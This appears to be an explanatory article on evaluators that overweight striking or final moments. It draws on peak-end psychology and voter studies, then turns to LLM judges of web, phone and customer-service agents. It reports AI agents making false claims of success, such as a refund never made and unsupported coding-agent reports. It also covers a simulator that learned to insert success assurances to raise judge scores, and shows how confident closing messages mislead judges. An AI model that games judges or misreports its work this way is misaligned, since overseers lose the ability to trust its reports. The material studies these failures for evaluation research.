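# Agents That Game Evaluators Who Overweight Salient or Final Moments

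## What it means to overweight salient or final moments

An evaluator overweights a moment in a task when it affects the score more than it affects the value of the work. People tend to overweight the most striking moment and the last one, and AI systems that score work can overweight a confident closing report. This is a familiar problem in elections and company accounts. It matters for AI because developers train agents on such scores, and training pushes agents toward whatever behaviour raises the score.

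### Agents, evaluators and rewards

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands or calls other software, then uses the results to choose its next action. The full record of what the agent did and saw during one task is its trajectory, also called a transcript or trace. The policy is the trained rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In a language model, the numerical parameters determine that rule, so training the agent means adjusting them.

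The evaluator is the person or AI system that scores a trajectory or its result. A language model that does the scoring is called an LLM judge. Reading a whole trajectory is slow, and often nobody does it. Programmers who give a job to a coding agent tend to come back later and read its summary, so the agent's own report often becomes the main account of what it changed and established, as Yang, He and colleagues observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).

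The usual way to train on evaluators' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers to the same request and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers according to those preferences. Finally, the first model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model stands in for the people because they could not read everything generated during training. Its scores reflect their good judgement, but also any other habits it has learned from their preferences.

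Standard RLHF leaves room for uneven weighting because it gives one number for the complete answer. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward often arrives step by step. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns a point for every step when the room is within two degrees of the target. A single number for a long piece of work doesn't show which parts earned it. If evaluators gave it mainly for the ending, training makes the whole trajectory more likely, including any careless work in the middle.

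Much of the work on learning from human preferences assumes that people don't overweight particular moments. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) makes this assumption explicit, stating that the person judges each step independently and then adds up the judgements accurately, with equal weight for each. The paper also describes this as doubtful when people watch a trajectory unfold, and predicts a bias towards the later and more intense parts. To try to weaken this bias, the experimenters looped each video endlessly and set no time limit.

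### Two runs of the same task

Suppose an agent translates a ten-chapter manual, one chapter per step, and every chapter is equally useful to the reader. A careful reviewer could grade each chapter from 0 to 10. In run A, every chapter deserves a 6. In run B, the first eight chapters deserve a 3 each and the last two deserve a 9 each.

| | Steps 1–8 | Steps 9–10 | Total quality | Best step | Last step | Average of best and last |
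|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6 each | 6 each | 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Run B | 3 each | 9 each | 42 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Run A is the better translation by 18 points, but an evaluator who averages the peak and the end gives it a 6 and run B a 9, and so prefers the worse run. This averaging is based on the peak-end rule, the finding that people's overall rating of an episode follows its most intense moment and its end. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) states the rule as a weighted average of the two.

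Some notation makes the fault exact. Let $q_t$ be the quality of step $t$. Let $c_t$ be the share of the task's value that depends on that step, and $w_t$ the share of the score that depends on it, with each set of shares adding up to 1. Then the value of the run and its score are

$$V=\sum_t c_t\,q_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\sum_t w_t\,q_t .$$

With ten equally useful chapters, every $c_t$ is one tenth. Run A has a value of 6 and a score of 6, so the evaluator happens to get it right. Run B has a value of 4.2 but a score of 9, because its last two chapters get a fifth of the weight in the value and all of the weight in the score.

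That score combines two kinds of weighting. Salience weighting gives the most striking moments more weight than their share of the value, wherever they fall. End weighting, also called recency weighting, does the same for the last moments, including the closing report. Reordering run B shows the difference. If the agent translates the two excellent chapters first and the eight poor ones afterwards, the total is still 42, but the best step is a 9 and the last a 3, so the peak-end average drops to 6, the same as run A's. An evaluator who went by the last step alone would give the reordered run a 3. An agent can prepare for end weighting if it knows when the task will finish. It can take advantage of salience weighting at any point by making one step stand out.

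### Effort shifting and misreporting

An agent facing such an evaluator can raise its score by effort shifting, which means moving real work towards the moments that count most, or by misreporting, which means making a moment or a report look better than the work behind it. Run B is an example of effort shifting. Compared with run A, the agent gives up 24 points of quality in the first eight chapters to gain 6 in the last two. It could get the same score of 9 by misreporting if it left the last two chapters at 3 as well and persuaded the evaluator that they deserve a 9. The total quality would then be 30.

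Public services provide everyday examples of both. In the early 2000s the British government rated English hospitals and ambulance services against published targets, and managers whose organisations did badly risked their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected the evidence on how the organisations responded. One target was for the share of emergency patients that a hospital dealt with within four hours. Surveys by the British Medical Association reported that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. This was effort shifting, because the hospitals really did add doctors to emergency care, but at the expense of the patients whose operations they cancelled.

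Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. At a third of the services, inspectors found evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. When response times are recorded honestly, the number of calls falls unevenly as the times get longer, with no unusual change at eight minutes. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of calls just after it. This was misreporting, because changing the records didn't make any ambulance arrive sooner.

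Effort shifting can be as serious as misreporting, even though the work is real. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. As Bevan and Hood point out, an overseer who sees only that an organisation has met its targets cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, whether the organisation met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or whether it has concealed a failure. An inspector can expose misreporting by comparing the claim with the facts, but effort shifting leaves the claim true, so the inspector has to look at the work that nobody scored.

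The clearest kind of misreport by an AI agent is a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a run as unfaithful if the final report describes more of the task as complete than the agent actually completed. An agent can also finish a job but misdescribe how it checked the result. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports by coding agents and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

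Agents often do honest work and make a false claim about it in the same run. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist in time, but the same errors came back. When the user objected, the agent re-examined its routine and found that the routine discarded every instruction it should have run, because each one began with a comment.

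### Why neither response needs an intention to deceive

Training can select for effort shifting and misreporting even if the agent never schemes, although words such as "gaming" suggest scheming. Lambert's thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It learns to heat the room when it is cold, without forming a plan, because actions that led to reward become more frequent. Similarly, some of an agent's many sampled runs happen to finish strongly or close on a confident note. If evaluators score those runs higher, the next version of the policy produces more of them, whether or not the agent represents anything about its evaluators.

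Yang and colleagues cite a case where it would be especially inappropriate to speak of scheming. Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator that predicts what an agent's tools would return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised the judges' scores without making the predictions more accurate.

Even when an agent's claim is plainly false, its behaviour may not reveal why it made the claim. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined embodied agents, which navigate and act in a scene and must report when they have finished. Some reported success after making no progress at all. The model may have misjudged the state of the task, or it may use the report as its default way to finish, and the test could not distinguish between the two. Human record-keeping can be similarly ambiguous. British auditors found that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting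 nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation. The damage is much the same for anyone who relies on the score. Intention matters more when choosing a remedy, since a clearer procedure will help confused staff but will not stop deliberate manipulation.

### When the end deserves the weight

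Giving the end a great deal of weight is sometimes right. If the task is to write a program that runs, a good first draft is worth nothing once the agent has replaced it with a broken one. A clumsy route to a working program does the user little harm. In the notation above, the final state has a $c_t$ of 1, so its $w_t$ should also be 1. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes coding tests built on this principle. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. The guide advises developers, in general, to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

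An evaluator who rightly judges a task only by how it ends can still go wrong by relying on the agent's final message instead of the final state. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome, in Anthropic's terms, is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Even when a run has a final state to inspect, some of its value can lie elsewhere. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the correct final state but break mandatory rules on the way. If an airline requires its agent to get the customer's consent before changing a booking, the consent has value of its own, but the final database may look the same whether or not the agent asked. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, that had earned a perfect score for their final state and final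 communication. An automated checker found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. Some of those breaches may not have mattered to a customer, so the figure is better evidence of how much a final check can miss than of how much value the runs lost.

We can sometimes tell whether evaluators are overweighting a moment by comparing their judgments with their own standard. Americans largely judge a president on the economy of the election year, but Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that voters intend to judge growth over the whole term. When asked directly, voters said they gave the four years roughly equal attention, with a little extra for the recent ones, according to Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*. Their emphasis on the election year is therefore a mistake by their own standard, though it would not be if they cared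 most about the present. The emphasis disappeared when the experimenters showed people total growth over the term, because voters had been using the final year as a substitute for a total they didn't have.

A reader of run B could have a better reason to focus on the last two chapters if they were deciding whether to hire the agent for another manual. They might take those chapters as the best evidence of how it will translate the next one. This is a sensible way to predict the agent's future work but a poor way to grade the manual it has just translated. In every case, a moment's weight in the score should match its share of what the score is supposed to measure.

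People in finance have faced the same incentive for decades, with known reporting dates and a great deal of money at stake. Banks and funds engage in window dressing, which means changing a balance sheet or portfolio for a reporting date and often reversing the change afterwards. Companies engage in earnings management, using accounting choices or real business decisions to move reported profit towards a target. Researchers sometimes have daily data, which lets them compare the reporting date with the days around it.

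## How people judge a sequence after it has ended

Psychologists have learned most about overweighted moments by studying pain and pleasure. They ask people to report how they feel every few seconds or minutes, then to rate the whole experience once it is over. They then work out which moments best predict the overall rating. Fewer studies have tested how people judge someone else's performance, but several of them use the same theory.

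### Running totals and snapshots

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compares two ways a person could reach an overall rating of an episode. They could keep a running total, so that every extra minute of pain makes the episode worse. Or they could average a few remembered moments, which is called the snapshot model and gives most moments no weight.

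Let $u_t$ be the strength of the person's feeling at moment $t$, and let $T$ be the last moment. A running total gives

$$\text{Total}=u_1+u_2+\dots+u_T ,$$

while the peak-end rule, the simplest version of the snapshot model, gives

$$\text{Rating}=\tfrac12\,(u_{\text{peak}}+u_T).$$

The peak-end formula doesn't include the length of the episode. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this duration neglect, meaning that length has little or no effect on the rating except through how the person felt along the way.

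In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort scores from 0 to 10, which another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as listening to loud drilling. One series was 2, 5, 8, and another was 2, 5, 8, 4, which added five more minutes of discomfort to the first. People judged the longer episode to be less unpleasant.

| Discomfort scores | Running total | Peak-end rating | Plain average |
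|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 | 4.75 |

Across all the episodes in that experiment, the peak and the end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and duration added only 3 per cent. The example in the table is strong evidence that people don't judge by a running total, but weaker evidence for the peak-end rule, because someone who averaged all the scores equally would also slightly prefer the longer episode.

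### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman then tested people's judgements of their own experiences. They showed 32 students short, plotless clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. The students moved a sliding knob to report their feelings from second to second, and after each clip they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. Each clip had two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw only one version of each clip.

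Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised the average mark from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. The longer unpleasant clips got worse marks, 65 against 55, but the students' discomfort had also grown as those clips went on. Once the peak and the end were accounted for, length made almost no further difference. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted the overall mark better than the peak and end combined, so the end mattered less than the name "peak-end rule" suggests.

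In a follow-up, 96 students ranked the clips after seeing all of them, and half knew beforehand that they would have to. The correlation between the length of an unpleasant clip and its ranking was 0.24 for those students and 0.12 for the students who had no warning. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it fits the idea that people lose track of duration more easily when they don't know what they will have to judge.

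*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known experiment. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant for most of them. Half had the longer trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though the shorter one would have meant less pain overall.

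The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort dropped clearly in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 noticed little or no improvement and split almost evenly. Most of the students could correctly say which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that information, so Kahneman and colleagues describe duration neglect as a failure of attention rather than of memory. In a repeat with 37 people who gave no second-by-second ratings, most again chose the longer trial (24 of 37).

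Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a hospital. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients reported their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. The gentler ending lowered average pain in the final three minutes from 2.5 to 1.7. It also lowered patients' later ratings of the whole procedure from 4.9 to 4.4 on a separate ten-point scale of discomfort.

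That half a point is more than equal weighting would produce. Three minutes are about a ninth of a 27-minute procedure, so making them 0.8 of a point less painful should lower a plain average by roughly 0.1. This calculation is approximate because the two scales measured slightly different things and the patients with the gentler ending also reported a little less pain earlier on. The effect on behaviour was less certain. Over the following five years, 53 per cent of the patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and the doctors' findings.

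### Why the average predicts ratings just as well

The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. It found a correlation of 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak and end of an experience and people's overall rating of it. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology and corresponds to about a third of the variation in ratings. The doctoral thesis on which the article is based, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), covered 85 studies of peaks and 95 of endings and found almost the same correlation.

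The peak and end of an experience predicted people's ratings better than its beginning, least intense moment, trend over time, or amount of variation. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of the whole experience predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did.

This limits what we can learn from the correlation. Suppose two reviewers grade ten translated manuals. The manuals differ in quality, but each is even from start to finish, so its best chapter, last chapter and average chapter deserve the same grade. If one reviewer reads everything and the other reads only the last chapter, they will give the same grades, and we can't tell from the grades which one skipped the rest. They would disagree only about an uneven manual like run B, which has two strong chapters at the end.

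In the film study, Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose clips that were fairly even, as many ordinary experiences are. The students' average feeling over a clip added no information beyond the peak and end. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' memories correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their pain at the worst moment (0.44) or over the last three minutes (0.33). The correlation for the middle three minutes was 0.40, also higher than for the end.

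The peak-end rule therefore predicts ratings well, but this doesn't prove that people ignore everything between the peak and the end. The experiments that changed only the ending are better evidence because they isolate its effect. They are also the closest to what happens when somebody shapes a performance to please a judge. A judge's reliance on the ending may be harmless until people start to arrange their endings.

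### Where the effect weakens or disappears

A moment gets extra weight only if people see it as the end. In a study for her doctorate, Fredrickson had pairs of strangers talk for several hours. Those who believed they were finished rated the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the last conversation, but those who expected to continue on another day did not. If endings mattered only because people remember recent events best, both groups should have relied on the last conversation.

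Small pleasures may not follow the peak-end rule. An earlier study found that children who got a chocolate bar and then some bubblegum were less satisfied than children who got only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, pointed out that the study was too small to detect even a large effect reliably, and ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In one, people rated a Mars bar at 5.72 out of 7 and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop at 5.76, although they rated a lollipop alone at only 4.53. The data favoured no peak-end effect over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. But receiving two sweets takes a few seconds, and people rated them immediately, so they had very little to remember.

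A long task has the opposite problem, because it contains many episodes, each with its own peak and end. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating Multi-episode Events*, treated multi-episode events as a boundary condition for the peak-end rule. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, collected 131,575 reports of well-being from 1,889 people in everyday life and later asked them to look back over the whole period. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced these later judgements, but how much depended on whether the question was general or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks.

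When someone judges a long piece of work, "the end" could be the final sentence of a report or the whole last day. The wording of the question they are asked may also change how much the end counts, which is useful because wording is easy to change.

### Judging somebody else's performance

A patient's overall rating of pain is partly a report of a feeling, but observers show the same habits. In an earlier colonoscopy study of 101 patients, the doctor and nurse each estimated the patient's total discomfort without seeing the patient's own reports. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, yet according to Kahneman and colleagues, length had no bearing on these estimates, which depended on the worst and final moments.

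Voters mean to judge a whole term in office, but they go by the election year. To find out why, Healy and Lenz ran more than two dozen surveys and experiments between 2010 and 2012, as Maclay (2014) reports in *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns*. One possible explanation was that voters forget the earlier years, and another was that they consider the election year more informative.

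Neither explanation fitted the results. In the experiments, people looked at graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term, then rated the economy under that president. They still gave the last year more weight, even though they had just seen all four. They stopped doing so when the graphs also showed the total. Lenz explains the mistake as attribute substitution, Kahneman's term for answering a hard question with the answer to an easier one, and puts much of the blame on news reports, which rarely give growth over the whole term.

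Lenz found a similar pattern in a poll about Barack Obama's first term (YouGov, 2012). People rated the economy in 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days", and over the whole period since 2008. A one-point difference in their rating for "these days" went with a difference of 0.44 in their rating for the whole period, compared with only 0.15 for 2011. The poll is weaker evidence than the experiments, because some people may have taken "these days" to include much of the term, and because people's opinion of the whole period could have influenced how they rated the present.

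Healy and Lenz want the US statistical agencies to publish the cumulative figure whenever they release the latest one. Their experiments support this, although they tested it on anonymous presidents, with no party loyalty or campaign to influence people's judgments. Presentation matters in other settings too. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, found that people neglected duration when they read about an experience in numbers but not when they saw it as a graph. A graph shows how long an experience lasted, but a graph of yearly growth still leaves the reader to add up the years. Someone who compares long AI transcripts to produce training data has to combine the parts in a similar way, usually without a total to consult.

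Voters may be reasonable to favour recent years if those years predict the future better. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012) ruled out this possibility with a game that Hart and Matthews (2023) describe and extend in *Quality Control*. An imaginary "allocator" made 16 payments to the player, who then chose whether to keep the same allocator for another 16 or draw a new one at random. Each allocator had a fixed quality, and its payments varied by chance around it, so early payments were exactly as informative as late ones. A sensible player would have judged the allocator by the average payment.

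Around 4,000 people played versions of the game. They gave recent payments too much weight, and they let good luck unrelated to the allocator affect their choice. Rhetoric that drew their attention to how they felt at the moment made them even more short-sighted.

Hart and Matthews made the setting more like staff appraisal. Their participants acted as factory managers who watched a new worker's output for 16 weeks and then either extended the worker's contract or hired a replacement. They earned a bonus for every unit their workers produced. In one experiment, with 764 people, Hart and Matthews tested whether participants gave more weight to the later weeks and found a "clear recency bias". Even so, participants across the experiments generally rewarded productive workers and replaced unproductive ones, without anyone summarising the figures for them. Hart and Matthews therefore drew a more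 favourable conclusion about people's judgement than Huber, Hill and Lenz had.

People can blame whoever acted last for a failure without giving that person extra credit for a success. Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024) had teams of three people take turns at a building task with a time limit. Reviewers who had no part in the task watched a video of it and decided which builder to hire. They were much less likely to hire the last builder when the team failed, but the last builder had no advantage over the first when the team succeeded. The reviewers had seen everyone's work, so a lack of information about the other builders doesn't explain the penalty. A worker facing such reviewers would gain more from avoiding a visible failure at the end than from producing an impressive finish.

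These experiments differ from a real annual appraisal, in which a manager has known the employee for a year, has other things to do and may have to defend the rating to the employee in person. But they show that people can overweight the end of a sequence even when it is short, they have all the evidence in front of them and they have money at stake.

### Do people change the timing of their effort?

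If judges overweight the end, the people they judge have a reason to save their best work for it. The evidence that people do this is much weaker than the evidence that judges overweight the end. Most of the experiments couldn't have detected it, because the allocators and factory workers being judged were not real people and couldn't learn that a good finish would help them.

Healy and Lenz rely on historical cases. In 1971 and 1972, President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, for policies that would stimulate the economy before the 1972 election. Nixon won by a landslide, and the policies were blamed in part for the high inflation that followed. Maclay reports that Healy and Lenz see similar efforts in Russia, Turkey and Mexico. These cases show that some leaders have tried to time growth for an election, but they don't show how common this is or how the economy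 would have developed if the election had fallen in another year.

Politicians also have limited control over when the economy grows. Lenz notes that growth in a given year is mostly chance, so a president who wants a boom in the fourth year often can't produce one. English hospitals had far more control when they drafted in extra staff while the government was measuring their emergency care. This is better evidence that people move real effort to the moments that count. However, the hospitals were responding to a published measurement period, and a manager's or voter's bias towards recent events is much less obvious to the people it affects.

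Overweighting the end of a term can do damage even if no politician changes the timing of their policies, because voters can select worse leaders just by re-electing whoever finishes strongly. Healy and Lenz warn that short-sighted voters are liable to elect the politicians who are best at manipulating the economy instead of those who are best at governing.

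## How AI judges weigh final messages and selected steps

An LLM judge can overweight the end of a run for two reasons. Its developers may show it only the end, or only the steps that look important. Or it may receive the whole record but rely on the closing message or some other outward sign of success. People in the experiments on presidents and factory workers saw everything and still favoured the end. AI judges can do the same, but many never receive the rest of the run.

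### Final, recent and selected screenshots

Much of the evidence comes from agents that operate websites, phones and desktop programs. These agents receive a new screenshot after each action, so a long run can produce more than a hundred images. Sending them all to a judge is expensive and may exceed its context window, the amount a model can take in at once. Developers therefore choose which screenshots the judge sees.

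Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, compared several of these choices. They built Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 realistic tasks on 136 live websites, and ran six web agents on it. At least two people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then measured how often each AI judge agreed with the human label, running the judges first on GPT-4o and then on o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

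| Judge | Main evidence from the run | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | Agreement with o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot and list of actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebVoyager | Every screenshot and the agent's final answer | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| AgentTrek | Actions and the agent's own reasoning | 66.9 | – |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and list of actions | 83.6 | 85.7 |

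These percentages are less impressive than they look. The agents failed about 61 per cent of their runs, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 61 per cent of the time. AgentTrek's figure covers only three of the agents, and marking all of their runs as failures would have scored about 70 per cent, which is higher than AgentTrek's score.

The final screenshot is a reasonable guide to short runs, but it becomes less reliable as runs get longer. With GPT-4o, Autonomous Evaluation agreed with people on 84.7 per cent of runs by SeeAct, which stopped after at most 25 steps, but on only 71.7 per cent of runs by OpenAI's Operator, which often produced more than 100 screenshots. Operator also succeeded more often, which might explain part of the difference, but agreement was also lower on Operator's longer runs than on its shorter ones.

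WebVoyager's agreement also fell as Operator's runs got longer, even though it receives every screenshot. Xue and colleagues blame the large number of images. They also found that the agents' final answers often contained invented details, which led WebVoyager to pass failed runs, so they left the final answer out of the input to their own judge, WebJudge. Its agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

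WebJudge first has a language model list the requirements stated in the task, such as a restaurant's location and rating. The model then describes every screenshot and scores its relevance to completing the task from 1 to 5. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the full list of actions, and the screenshots that scored 3 or more.

Scoring screenshots for relevance keeps important evidence from the middle of a run, but the weighting is still uneven. The score depends on whether a screenshot helps show that the agent completed the task. If the agent did something it shouldn't have, such as ordering a second item, the screenshot of it could score low and be dropped, leaving only a line in the list of actions.

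Other judges see the last few screenshots. *StainFlow* (2026) describes one, DigiRL, that receives the last two and decides mainly by the last. The paper points out that DigiRL can miss information the agent found earlier, or changes it made before submitting a form. Another judge, ZeroGUI, takes every screenshot, but when a run was too long for the model, *StainFlow* dropped the earliest ones, so the first steps could not affect the verdict.

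Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested how seeing only the end of a run affects a judge's accuracy. They collected 931 runs by phone agents and had people label them. They then gave a judge the same instructions with either the final screenshot alone or up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. The extra screenshots raised accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 83.8 to 90.8 per cent. The gain might be larger on long tasks, since only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots.

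Choosing screenshots by their apparent importance didn't make the judge more accurate than spacing them evenly. When Wang and colleagues limited the judge to eight screenshots, it was 89.6 per cent accurate with evenly spaced ones and 89.3 per cent accurate with ones chosen around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps. A version of WebJudge adapted for phones processed 20 times as much material as the judge that used evenly spaced screenshots but was less accurate, at 87.6 per cent against 90.8 per cent.

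*SeekJudge* (2026) reports that judges got worse at reading the decisive screenshot when they also received others from the same run. Developers therefore can't ensure that a judge weighs every step properly just by giving it every screenshot.

### Judges that have seen the earlier steps

Wang and colleagues also looked at the 48 runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. In 12 of them, the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence of success, an error the researchers call last-frame anchoring. Four of the five methods had access to earlier steps, as screenshots, text or a summary, so at least three of those four misjudged each of these 12 runs.

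In one of these cases, an agent created a folder as instructed and then moved to another screen. The judges failed it because the folder was no longer visible. End weighting can therefore penalise an agent that has completed its task if the result isn't visible at the end.

A convincing final result can hide a failure. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a long desktop run that every judge passed because of the finished export, although an earlier preview showed the text at the top instead of in the centre. In another run, a phone agent gave a well-written answer recommending a park, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of the three judges passed that run.

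Several papers on LLM judges use "recency bias" to mean a preference for text labelled with a recent date, which is different from last-frame anchoring. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two answers, one labelled as coming from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. Most of the six models strongly favoured whichever answer had the later date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) found a similar preference when models ranked passages with artificial publication dates added. Neither experiment tested whether judges overweight the last step of a task. However, judges in the first experiment rarely mentioned the date when they explained their choices, which suggests that a judge's explanation is a poor guide to what influenced it.

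### Accepting the agent's account

A judge that reads the agent's reasoning can accept the agent's account of what happened without checking it. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges. Most of these judges saw the final page, as a screenshot or a text outline, along with the agent's actions and reasoning.

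The main measure was precision, the share of the runs a judge passed that had succeeded. The best judge had a precision of 69.8 per cent, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. If developers train an agent on these verdicts, every mistaken pass rewards a failed run.

In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. In another, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this in its explanation, although the agent had never applied the filter.

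The judges were also poor at identifying unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The experts had recorded whether each agent took such actions. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported them, the experts agreed only about 7 per cent of the time.

The benchmarks' official checks, which apply fixed rules to each task, were more precise (83.8 per cent) but much too strict, recognising only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer about the nearest national park because the agent replied with a full sentence instead of just the park's name. When Xue and colleagues later tested WebJudge with o4-mini on the same runs, its precision was 82 per cent, though it too rejected many successful runs.

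Newer judges have come closer to human standards. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures judges' agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On two sets of runs, its new judge scored 0.64 and 0.58 against people's verdicts on the outcome, compared with 0.44 and 0.26 for WebJudge and 0.31 and 0.13 for WebVoyager. On the second set, people's agreement with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57, about the same as the new judge's agreement with them.

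### Confident language and false success

Advani tested more directly whether the wording of an ending influences a judge. The study used 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a test in which simulated customers ask an airline, a shop or a telecoms company for help. A program compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says.

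The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani counted a failure as a false success if the closing message used words of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and no phrase that admitted failure or handed the customer to a human. Of the failures, 616 were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5 per cent of them.

Five judges then assessed about 300 of the runs under five conditions. In three, they received the full run, the run without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tools' output. In the other two, they received the full run with either a checklist of things to verify or instructions to go through it turn by turn.

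Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose we pick one false success and one real success at random, and let $s$ be how strongly the judge suspects each run of having failed. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{false}}>s_{\text{real}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{false}}=s_{\text{real}}).$$

This is the probability that the judge rates the false success as more suspicious, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

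| Judge | Full run | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any condition. The checklist and the turn-by-turn instructions barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.632 when it also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

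Removing the closing message improved four of the five judges, so the message probably misled them. But the best score rose only from 0.576 to 0.640, which is still closer to guessing than to reliable detection. Most of the difficulty must come from something else, such as working out from a long list of actions whether the agent made the right change to the right booking.

Advani also measured the effect of confident language on three of the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with language suggesting completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with language suggesting honest failure, regardless of the actual outcome. The comparison used different runs, which may have differed in other ways.

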